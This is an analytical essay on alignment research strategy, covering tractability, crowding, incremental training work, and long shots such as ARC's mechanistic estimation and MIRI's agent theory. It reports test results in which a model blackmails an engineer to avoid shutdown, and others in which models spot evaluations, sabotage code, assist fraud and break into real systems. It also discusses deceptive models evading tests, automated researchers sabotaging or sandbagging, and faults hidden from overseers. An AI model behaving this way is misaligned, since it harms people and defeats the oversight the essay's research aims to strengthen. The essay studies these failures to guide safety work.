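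A problem's tractability depends largely on feedback. In a forum discussion of why interpretability had become so popular, one researcher said that it offers well-defined projects and quick evidence of whether an idea works, while many problems that matter more for superintelligence are miserable to work on. The same researcher often argues that more people should attempt those problems. Others said that interpretability helps people's careers because it teaches skills that well-paid machine-learning jobs require and companies know how to judge the work. Some suspected that companies fund it because it helps them build stronger models, but several participants doubted that it had helped much so far.

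Progress in AI has also changed which problems look tractable. One commenter on *PSA* recalled that around 2021 many people expected human-level AI to require a deep theory of intelligence, which might also have shown how to steer such AI. Developers got much further by trial and error than expected, so it became harder to see where abstract theory would fit. Another participant replied that ARC's methods are meant for the same language models companies build, but also thought that incremental work naturally becomes more attractive as present-day problems come to resemble long-term ones.

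Another defence of the field is that most work in any field is weak. The reviewer who defended tractability quoted the researcher Leo Gao, who says that bad incentives produce a lot of poor research everywhere and that a few people do good work anyway. If alignment is a strong-link problem, a hundred extra researchers on minor problems do little harm unless they take money, supervision or attention that better projects need. Wentworth complains partly that they do take attention, and he wants people who tackle the central problems to have a separate community that rewards such work.

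He proposes recruiting different people rather than reassigning existing researchers. He thinks progress on the central problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and he blames student effective altruism clubs for recruiting people without it. The critical reviewer replied that he was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS. His argument does not imply that Alice should have stayed, because she had no way forward and another year would probably have added nothing.

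### Whether researchers speed each other up

Nate Soares doubts that more alignment researchers would bring a solution much closer, because he thinks they do not "stack". Researchers would stack perfectly if four times as many skilled people finished the job in a quarter of the time. In his experience, anyone with the vision to lead an agenda starts a new one. He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's research and Christiano's, and he does not think adding Wentworth speeds up either. He thinks assistants and good support might make one leader about twice as fast. He tried several ways to get multiple leaders to work in the same direction, and none worked.

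Soares illustrates the problem with a deliberately crude model. If every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years of study, a hundred leaders would not find a solution any sooner than one. He adds that real approaches take different lengths of time, so extra leaders help somewhat. How much they help depends on how widely those times vary. The table shows the average number of years until the first success if every approach eventually works.

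| Time one leader needs | One leader alone | One leader with support | Ten separate leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Any time from 20 to 40 years, all equally likely | 30 | 15 | 21.8 |
| Equally likely to succeed at any moment, 30 years on average | 30 | 15 | 3 |

In the first two rows, supporting one leader well saves more time than finding nine more leaders. In the last row, which fits a problem that needs one lucky insight, the extra leaders save far more. The first row fits a problem that needs decades of learning in a fixed order. Soares's view is close to the second row, since he expects extra people to save some time but not much.

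Spreading out has another advantage if some approaches never work. Suppose each approach takes exactly 30 years and has a 10 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. Ten leaders pursuing different approaches then have a 65 percent chance of finding a solution after 30 years, compared with 10 percent for one leader. The solution does not come any sooner, so the extra approaches are worth much less if superintelligence arrives in ten years.

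If researchers on the same agenda barely help one another, moving some of them elsewhere does the agenda little harm. But this applies only to people beyond the few who provide useful support. In Soares's model, taking away the assistants who double a leader's speed would delay that leader's work by 15 years.

One reply to Soares was that work on some agendas combines much better than work on the ones he chose. Several groups work on interpretability and on ways to supervise stronger models, and they can use one another's tools and results. Another suggestion in the reply was that an agenda may not be very productive if its proponent fails for years to persuade anyone else to join. Good approaches should gradually attract people as AI improves and the problem becomes clearer. On this account, popular agendas attract people partly because newcomers can contribute to them. Soares's examples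 may also have been unusually hard to combine, since he picked people known for developing their own views of the whole problem.

### Crowded or merely large

An agenda is crowded if another person would add less there than elsewhere, which can't be determined from headcount alone. Reverse engineering has perhaps 150 people and ARC's agenda perhaps 5. If returns were logarithmic, one more person would add as much to either agenda only if doubling in size helped reverse engineering 30 times as much as it helped ARC's agenda. That factor could be anywhere from 10 to 200, using the extremes of Arb Research's headcount ranges. The calculation also assumes that the next person could do either job equally well, which is not true of Alice.

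Paper counts do not settle the question either. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, fewer than one per FTE, and six for the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda. Its lists are selective, and a paper may not bring a solution any closer. Even a reliable average of output per researcher would not show how much one more researcher would add.

Iterative alignment, red-teaming and safeguards are probably crowded from a donor's point of view. Companies need this work for their products and would pay for much of it anyway, so a grant may only replace money they would have spent. Similarly, a researcher who joins one of these teams may take a place that another capable person would have filled. The work can still be important, and someone much better at it than the next applicant could add a lot.

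Within interpretability, sparse coding shows the clearest signs of crowding. It had 50 to 100 people working on it and, in Arb Research's words, funding from "everyone, roughly". In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using the method on practical tasks and gave it a lower priority. This suggests that researchers sometimes leave a popular method when the evidence turns against it. Interpretability as a whole may still have plenty of useful work to do, since its researchers disagree about which methods to use and many of its main questions remain open.

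The small theoretical agendas look neglected, but they may be short of people rather than money. The learning-theoretic agenda, for example, had three people and four listed funders. Where an agenda depends on a few people who can see how to make progress, a donor may do more good by paying to find and train another than by giving the existing ones a larger budget.

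## The case for incremental progress

Incremental work could make AI much safer without a single breakthrough. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 20 percent, and ten improvements each remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they cut it to 7 percent. A long shot with a 10 percent chance of removing the entire risk removes as much, on average, as one of those improvements, so the choice between them depends on the resources each requires.

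The case for incremental progress also depends on whether the improvements address every source of risk. If half of the 20 percentage points of risk come from a failure that none of the ten improvements addresses, together they lower the risk only to 13.5 percent. A long shot that could remove all the remaining risk is then worth almost four times as much as an eleventh improvement.

People who work on existing models find out quickly when they are wrong. If each idea has a 10 percent chance of working and takes two weeks to test, a team can try 26 in a year and has a 94 percent chance of at least one success. A team that needs a year to test one idea has a 10 percent chance of success in that time.

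Today's models also increasingly show problems that were once hypothetical, such as behaving well because they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, did this so often that its results on alignment tests became hard to trust. Interpretability researchers repaired the tests by suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this case to argue that current models are among the best available stand-ins for more capable ones.

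The most ambitious version of the incremental case is that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a nearer goal, an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product that a start-up builds first. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and may be possible even if people can't build an aligned superintelligence directly. It would also do the research much faster than people.

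### Christiano's defence of incremental work

*PSA*, a post by Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett about how few people work on superintelligence, drew a long reply defending incremental work. Paul Christiano evidently wrote the reply, since another participant addressed him by name in answering it. His defence is more persuasive because he leads ARC and has more reason than most to favour ambitious theory.

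He thinks ARC is doing some of the most promising work on methods that would hold at any level of capability, but that it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building *model organisms*, models that researchers train to misbehave to study the cause. He finds it plausible that better measurement and scientific understanding will matter most, though he considers foundational work undervalued.

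Another participant in the *PSA* discussion guessed at why people discount work on current models, but only partly agreed with the reasons. One was that success with today's systems may reveal little about superintelligence. Another was that anyone trying to align today's systems will drift towards methods that work only because the systems are weak, since those offer the easiest gains. For example, a company can catch some misconduct by reading a model's written reasoning, but only while the model needs to write it down.

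### Trial and error or theory

One participant in the discussion claimed that since the eighteenth century nearly every new science had grown from trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, with deeper theory usually coming later. On that view, alignment researchers should expect to learn most from experiments on real models.

Others offered counterexamples. Einstein developed general relativity between 1907 and 1915 largely from abstract principles, and nobody detected the gravitational waves he predicted until 2015. The first participant replied that general relativity was a well-known exception. Another counterexample was stealth aircraft. By one estimate, based largely on one engineer's account, calculating the right shape made an aircraft 1,000 to 10,000 times harder to see on radar, while better materials contributed only a factor of ten.

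Building nuclear reactors took both theory and experiment. By 1940 physicists knew that splitting a uranium atom released one to three fast neutrons, that carbon could slow them down, and that a chain reaction would grow exponentially once each generation of neutrons produced a larger one. But they couldn't calculate from first principles whether a particular pile of uranium and carbon would reach that point, partly because traces of impurities mattered. Their theory was incomplete, but from it they knew to build experimental piles and measure the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the one before. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure they could use to tell when a model is about to become dangerous.

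Trial and error also requires mistakes that people can survive. Work on explosives continued after an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, but a mistake with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. One participant compared this to canning, which people invented before they knew about germs. Someone who understood germs would think of boiling the can on the first attempt, while everyone else might need many attempts. Defenders of incremental work can answer that most attempts will be on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they still have to explain how much of what they learn will carry over to the first system strong enough to cause one.

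Breakthroughs may also depend on small improvements. Leo Gao suggested studying this question historically and listed five possible answers. Incremental work might have almost no effect on when breakthroughs happen, or it might help only by drawing money and attention to a field, or only by reassuring funders who want visible results. In these three cases, a patient funder could pay for ambitious work directly. But many breakthroughs might start as attempts at small improvements, or need small improvements as a foundation. A field that cut its incremental work would then lose breakthroughs too. The history of reactors suggests that breakthroughs need small improvements as a foundation more than it suggests that incremental work has almost no effect, though one case can't settle the question for alignment.

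### What "Teaching Claude Why" achieved

The best-documented success of incremental work is the improvement of Claude models on a test called agentic misalignment. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma. In one example, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of runs. According to Anthropic's announcement of *Teaching Claude Why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

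Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic did it. They first considered whether other parts of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of it was ordinary conversation, while the test asked the model to act on its own with software tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to behave as AIs do in fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

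The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training data is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
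| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times as large, even though the AI in the advice examples never faced a temptation. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

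Training on temptations produced good test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. Anthropic trained it directly on situations like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

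In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Few of the stories were related to blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

These results partly rebut the case against incremental work. Some training on current models carries over to situations that look quite different, and researchers learned which kind does by running many cheap experiments. But they tested only situations they had thought of, and they used small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work, and they call aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

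### Failures that the training did not prevent

Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and later models have still misbehaved in new ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Claude models also broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to the company's security practices and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but those safeguards are a separate layer of protection, and their absence does not explain the models' behaviour.

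In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, so the criticism is internal. It is compatible with the earlier success, because Kutasov and colleagues found that most of the obvious training data generalised badly and that a few carefully made datasets did much better. The new failures suggest that even the better methods leave gaps as models take on new kinds of work.

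Few people deny that training has improved current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) calls most of them "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. Incremental researchers want to find faults while models are still fairly weak, because each fault gives them something to fix.

The danger is that overseers will fix only the faults they can see. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes problems less visible, because it favours behaviour whose flaws people overlook. Suppose a model has 100 faults and overseers can see 90 of them. If training removes 81 of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones, 9 visible and 10 hidden faults remain. The model is much better, but overseers now miss more than half of its faults instead of a tenth. It becomes more dangerous only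 if overseers respond to its good record by trusting it with much more.

Some existing ways of finding faults are also becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may find fewer faults by reading that reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on tools to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. This work is also incremental, but it might not have been possible without years of more speculative research on how to interpret neural networks.

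### Whether slow research can finish in time

AI is improving fast enough to threaten any agenda that needs a decade. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. At the older rate, it would reach 89 hours. Most of the tasks involve software, so a seven-week horizon would not mean that a model could do seven weeks of work in every job.

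AI is now also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing speed-up. Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The twofold estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

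The table shows how much this matters if superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any moment. To match a two-year project, a ten-year project has to be more likely to work if completed, and the last column shows by what factor.

| Average wait for superintelligence | Two-year project finishes first | Ten-year project finishes first | Advantage the ten-year project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
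| 2 years | 37% | 0.7% | 55 times |
| 5 years | 67% | 14% | 5 times |
| 10 years | 82% | 37% | 2.2 times |

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues the opposite. If nothing people can do soon will reduce the risk, a long project is the better choice even if it will probably not finish. This holds no matter how soon superintelligence may arrive.

The argument is valid, but it requires near-term work to have almost no chance of success. With an average wait of five years, a ten-year project with a 10 percent chance of working beats a two-year project only if the latter's chance is below about 2 percent. The essay's author does not accept the premise and favours funding a mix of projects. A commenter added that nobody could justify it, since people had hardly begun trying near-term approaches. Results such as those of Kutasov and colleagues have made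 it even harder to claim that near-term work can achieve nothing, though a firm believer in the sharp left turn would say they don't bear on superintelligence.

Some researchers have already moved towards quicker results. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, and now gives more weight to research that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. One commenter on that piece objected that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world. This is a good reason for a society to fund open-ended science, but a weaker reason to choose it for a problem with a deadline, because the benefits of Newton's and Darwin's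 discoveries took generations to arrive.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI could also help slow agendas finish sooner. Cotra estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Some of that progress comes from buying more computing power, so software progress must have sped up by more than two times, perhaps two to three. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

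A tenfold speed-up would turn ten years of work into one only if it applied to all of the work. If half of a ten-year agenda is judgement that AI can't yet speed up, the agenda still takes five and a half years.

Carlsmith expects the speed-up to be uneven. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Much empirical alignment research is like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people check it mainly by thinking about it, and alignment researchers disagree even about which existing work is good. An AI might then learn to produce work that merely impresses its evaluators. It might also sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of automated empirical work would help people develop better ways to evaluate conceptual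 research.

The evidence so far fits this expectation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the scores to improve it. The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

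Models did much worse where nobody could score the work automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

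Despite these weaknesses, AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can evidently produce ideas that experts missed when the question is precise and a proof can settle it.

AI may soon help theoretical agendas that can state what they need to prove. For example, someone who wants to show that a training procedure becomes safe with enough data may be able to give the problem to an AI and check the proof by computer. But the check would confirm only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People would still have to decide whether the assumptions describe a real neural network and whether the theorem's definition of "safe" is the right one. Most alignment problems also lack the precise statements that mathematicians had already written for their open problems.

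Making exploration easier therefore helps much less when checking is unreliable. Suppose AI lets researchers try 100 unlikely ideas, each with a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63 percent. But if reviewers mistake 5 percent of the failures for successes, they will approve about five bad ideas for every good one. Formal proofs nearly eliminate this problem in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for a claim that a method will align a superintelligence.

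Automation also changes which incremental work is worth a person's time. A researcher who spends the next few years reducing faults that benchmarks already measure may be competing with agents that do it better and more cheaply. It is more urgent to find out whether those agents report their results honestly or quietly sabotage some of the work, because developers need to know that before they can safely hand over the rest of the research.

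## Long shots that alignment researchers have tried

Few alignment researchers have published odds for their own agendas. Paul Christiano did when he returned to ARC in 2026, so ARC's plan is the easiest long shot to examine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AE Studio and others made earlier bets with less precise predictions. None of these efforts has yet produced a method for aligning a superintelligence.

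### A backup for existing methods

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes ARC as a backup plan in case existing methods break down, meaning developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that this happens before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Other safety work would then buy time, probably months or years rather than decades. He thinks a four-year delay would be less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

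He also doubts that researchers would use the time well, because immediate threats would take up most of their attention and AI systems might still be poor at the conceptual research that a new method requires. He doesn't expect the failures to teach people much either. He thinks a model that hacks a company to earn reward is not very different from one that tries to take over a government, except that the second is smarter. He therefore wants some people to work on a new method now.

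### How ARC's plan would work

Developers usually learn how a model behaves by running it on many inputs. ARC wants to predict behaviour from the model's internal workings instead, an approach it calls *mechanistic estimation*. A researcher at ARC illustrates the difference by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect half, and the 1,000 results change it only for those 1,000 numbers, so it stays almost exactly at 50 percent.

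A deceptive model may behave well in every test but cause harm when it gets an opportunity that no test included. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect this from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation. During training, ARC's software would look for structure as it formed in the weights and record it in an explanation. An estimator would use the explanation to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, and developers would train the model to lower that figure.

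ARC wants a complete explanation of a neural network that an algorithm can use, so people would not need to read it. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a human to understand. Most interpretability researchers instead want a partial understanding that people can use.

Christiano gives the example of a chess program that plays badly on purpose in certain positions. ARC's method would predict a lower chance of winning in those positions, because the explanation would include whatever caused the bad play, but it would never show that the program was not trying. Developers could similarly use the method to estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt. This would not catch a takeover that investigators could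 never notice, and Christiano says ARC still has philosophical work to do on that case.

The plan depends on Christiano's two bets, that good explanations exist and that finding them is not much harder than producing the behaviour was. For the first, he points out that surprising results elsewhere have explanations. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm works 99 percent of the time when it was expected to work 1 percent of the time, people can eventually work out why. Neural networks are the main exception so far. Researchers can measure how often a model solves one kind of mathematics problem, but they cannot calculate that rate from the way the model works. Christiano thinks networks differ from other computations only in being more complex.

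The second bet is riskier. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Developers produce a network's behaviour by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's score. ARC hopes the same procedure can also find explanations for that behaviour.

### What ARC has achieved

ARC's main result so far is about untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm for estimating the average output, over random inputs, of a multilayer perceptron (a simple network in which each layer feeds the next) with random weights. For a network with n neurons per layer and an acceptable error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network.

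In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as a million samples, a method of this kind can sometimes estimate a one-in-100-million probability to within 30 percent. A million samples would have only a 1 percent chance of including such an event.

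The algorithms often took longer than sampling in practice, because ARC had not adapted them to the hardware. ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked but did not beat ordinary training. The method's largest limitation is that it relies on the weights being random. ARC compares its result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step, which ARC expects to be much harder, is to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

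Christiano says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Its test cases include tiny models that learn tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Researchers had only partly explained one of these models, which has 432 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large.

The overview by ARC's researcher lists four things the plan needs and a fifth that would help:

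| Part of the plan | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match or beat sampling | Successful for wide random networks and some other problems |
| Finding structure during training and giving it to the estimator | No example of any difficulty that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world data | Specific technical questions, but little work on them |
| Defining which behaviour to reward | Very little recent work |
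| Detecting good results that have the wrong cause (optional) | No precise mathematical proposal |

ARC has made optimistic forecasts before. Its earlier account of the plan, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, names three challenges: defining an explanation formally, finding explanations, and checking whether a particular behaviour happens for the reason given. It predicts significant progress on the first and third within six months. ARC later gave lower priority to both a general formal language for explanations and the work on checking causes. This is a reason for caution about its newer timetable, although ARC found its result on random networks only after changing direction.

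The agenda still takes few people. ARC's staff page has listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, so outsiders can work on one part of the plan without joining ARC.

### How much depends on each estimate

The ambitious goals to which Christiano gives a 10 percent chance include finding explanations automatically for models trained on real data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He does not give a formula that connects this figure with his example of takeover risk falling from 20 to 19.6 percent, but a simple one shows which estimates matter most:

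reduction in risk = b × t × p × r.

Here b is the chance that existing methods break down, t is the chance of a takeover if they do, p is ARC's chance of success, and r is the share of that takeover risk that ARC's success would remove and nobody else would have. Christiano puts p at 10 percent and gives a range for b with a midpoint of 25 percent. Setting t and r at 40 percent each reproduces his example, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points.

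| Change to the starting figures | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 points |
| Existing methods break down 20% of the time | 0.32 |
| Existing methods break down 30% of the time | 0.48 |
| ARC has a 1% chance of success | 0.04 |
| ARC has a 20% chance of success | 0.80 |
| Success removes 10% of the takeover risk | 0.10 |
| Success removes 80% of the takeover risk | 0.80 |

Christiano's range for the chance that existing methods break down makes little difference. His estimate of ARC's chance of success matters far more, because informed people disagree about it by much more than a factor of two. The share of the risk that success would remove matters just as much, but he has published no figure for it.

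His own main argument against the project concerns the other 70 to 80 percent of possible futures. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle handle broadly superhuman AI but that developers would apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. In the worked example, 10 of the 20 percentage points of risk come from breakdown and the other 10 from futures like these. Cutting those other 10 points by 4 percent would do as much good as ARC. Anyone who could do more than that by improving existing methods, with the same people and money, should do so instead.

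Christiano argues that if every safety project of ARC's size were equally promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. For instance, fifty projects that each removed 2 percent of the remaining risk would together lower total risk from 20 to 7.3 percent. This is a good reason to judge ARC as one bet among many, but the argument requires forty-nine other projects of similar quality, and Christiano thinks very few are as good.

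### Objections to ARC's plan

The most detailed criticism comes from Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because of doubts about the ambitious plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi gives the plan about a 0 percent chance of success and reports that people at ARC usually gave it 10 to 20 percent.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, for reasons that lie in American history. ARC has to accept such a fact without explaining it. But if ARC also accepts as a basic fact that the model behaves nicely when asked, the explanation will not show whether the model is being deceptive. Trying to explain everything could fail too. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned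 why both are true. Software that looked for the deepest explanation could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception.

Christiano evidently wrote the 2026 reply to this criticism. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting. In chess, for example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing the queen lowers a model's chance of winning, without playing any games. It would accept unexplained facts only about outside data, preferably simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. According to the reply, the new plan is bolder and easier to prove wrong, so ARC should succeed or fail faster. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

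Two people with inside knowledge therefore gave much the same plan chances of about 0 and about 10 percent, which shows how hard it is to tell an unlikely idea from a hopeless one. Part of the gap may come from how they treat small probabilities. Matolcsi writes that the stakes were so high that if he had given any higher chance merely for fear of overconfidence, he would have been obliged to work at ARC. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he also recalls that outsiders soon asked him what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and he could not answer. If someone can work on an agenda for more than a year without learning what its central term means, funders will find the agenda very hard to evaluate.

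A reader of Christiano's announcement objected that alignment is not a property of a model, because the same act can be helpful or manipulative depending on what a person wanted and why, and the weights do not contain that information. Another reader asked how ARC's explanations would keep their intended meaning. Christiano answered that ARC is working first on questions with precise meanings. He has ideas about how to point a system at less well-defined things in the world, but says they are far from complete. The objection about context is weaker for some catastrophes, and even the reader who raised it accepted that ARC's tools could help establish whether a system had opened forbidden files or hidden information.

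ARC would also need AI companies to cooperate unusually early. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The structure of a finished network might be just as hard to recover, so ARC wants to watch it form during training. Matolcsi points out that a company might already have trained its base model years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch, which few companies would do willingly.

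Another reader warned that compact explanations of how AI systems do difficult tasks could help people build more efficient systems. If so, partial success could be worse than failure, because ARC's methods might make AI more efficient before they made it safer.

One critic in the discussion argued that most of what people call alignment techniques is ordinary reinforcement learning in slightly different settings. As evidence, the critic said that recent security incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in models from all the companies, despite large differences in the companies' investment in alignment. Christiano was more hopeful about such techniques. The criticism strengthens the case for ARC, because if the critic is right and existing methods have a 60 percent chance of breaking down, ARC's contribution in the formula rises to almost 1 percentage point.

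ARC might also produce something useful without reaching its main goal. Another member of the team told Matolcsi that a formal theory of explanations that worked on neural networks would probably have many uses, even if the current plan for it failed. Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce a useful technique by accident, as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

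### MIRI's theory of agents

MIRI made an earlier and broader theoretical bet on agent foundations. Its researchers hoped to have a basic theory of agents before anyone built a powerful agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared what the field needed to Newton's mechanics, which lets engineers calculate a rocket's path instead of learning from crashes.

The agenda produced mathematical results, including one that Christiano and others published in 2013 on how to define truth in a logic that uses probabilities. Another showed how programs that can prove things about each other's code could cooperate. But nobody has turned this mathematics into a method for aligning a real model. One of the researchers who worked on the cooperation result wrote in 2026 that the field has little connection to the AI now in development, and called it "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy.

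The work was cheap compared with what funders spent elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. That year it also gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI.

Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and on AI governance, argued in 2026 that Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more funding. MIRI had recognised the dangers of advanced AI years before most experts took them seriously, which he considers strong evidence of deep understanding. Ngo now works on agent foundations and acknowledges the conflict of interest, though he dismissed the field for his first five years in AI safety. Recognising a problem early is also weaker evidence of the ability to solve it than of understanding it.

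One reply to Ngo doubted that intelligence is simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have thought the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. He admits that not every field has found such a theory. Because his examples are all successes, they don't show how often a search like MIRI's succeeds. Another participant argued that only a few people have ever seriously tried to find such a theory. If that is right, MIRI's failure to produce a usable method so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

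The discussion also covered whether MIRI did harm. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out that MIRI once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, which could have been extremely dangerous. Participants disagreed about how long MIRI kept that plan. Ngo replied that MIRI's approach failed safely because it began with theory, and without the theory there was nothing to build.

MIRI's contacts may have had larger effects than its mathematics. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm later backed the company. Concern about AI risk also helped persuade Elon Musk and Sam Altman to start OpenAI. Ngo estimates that Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of all donations OpenAI ever received. On his account, that respectable grant did more to speed up AI than the grant for MIRI's stranger research. An unusual theory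 may therefore be safer to fund, so a funder that wants to limit harm has to consider what a project would build and whom it would strengthen.

### Mistakes that leave something useful

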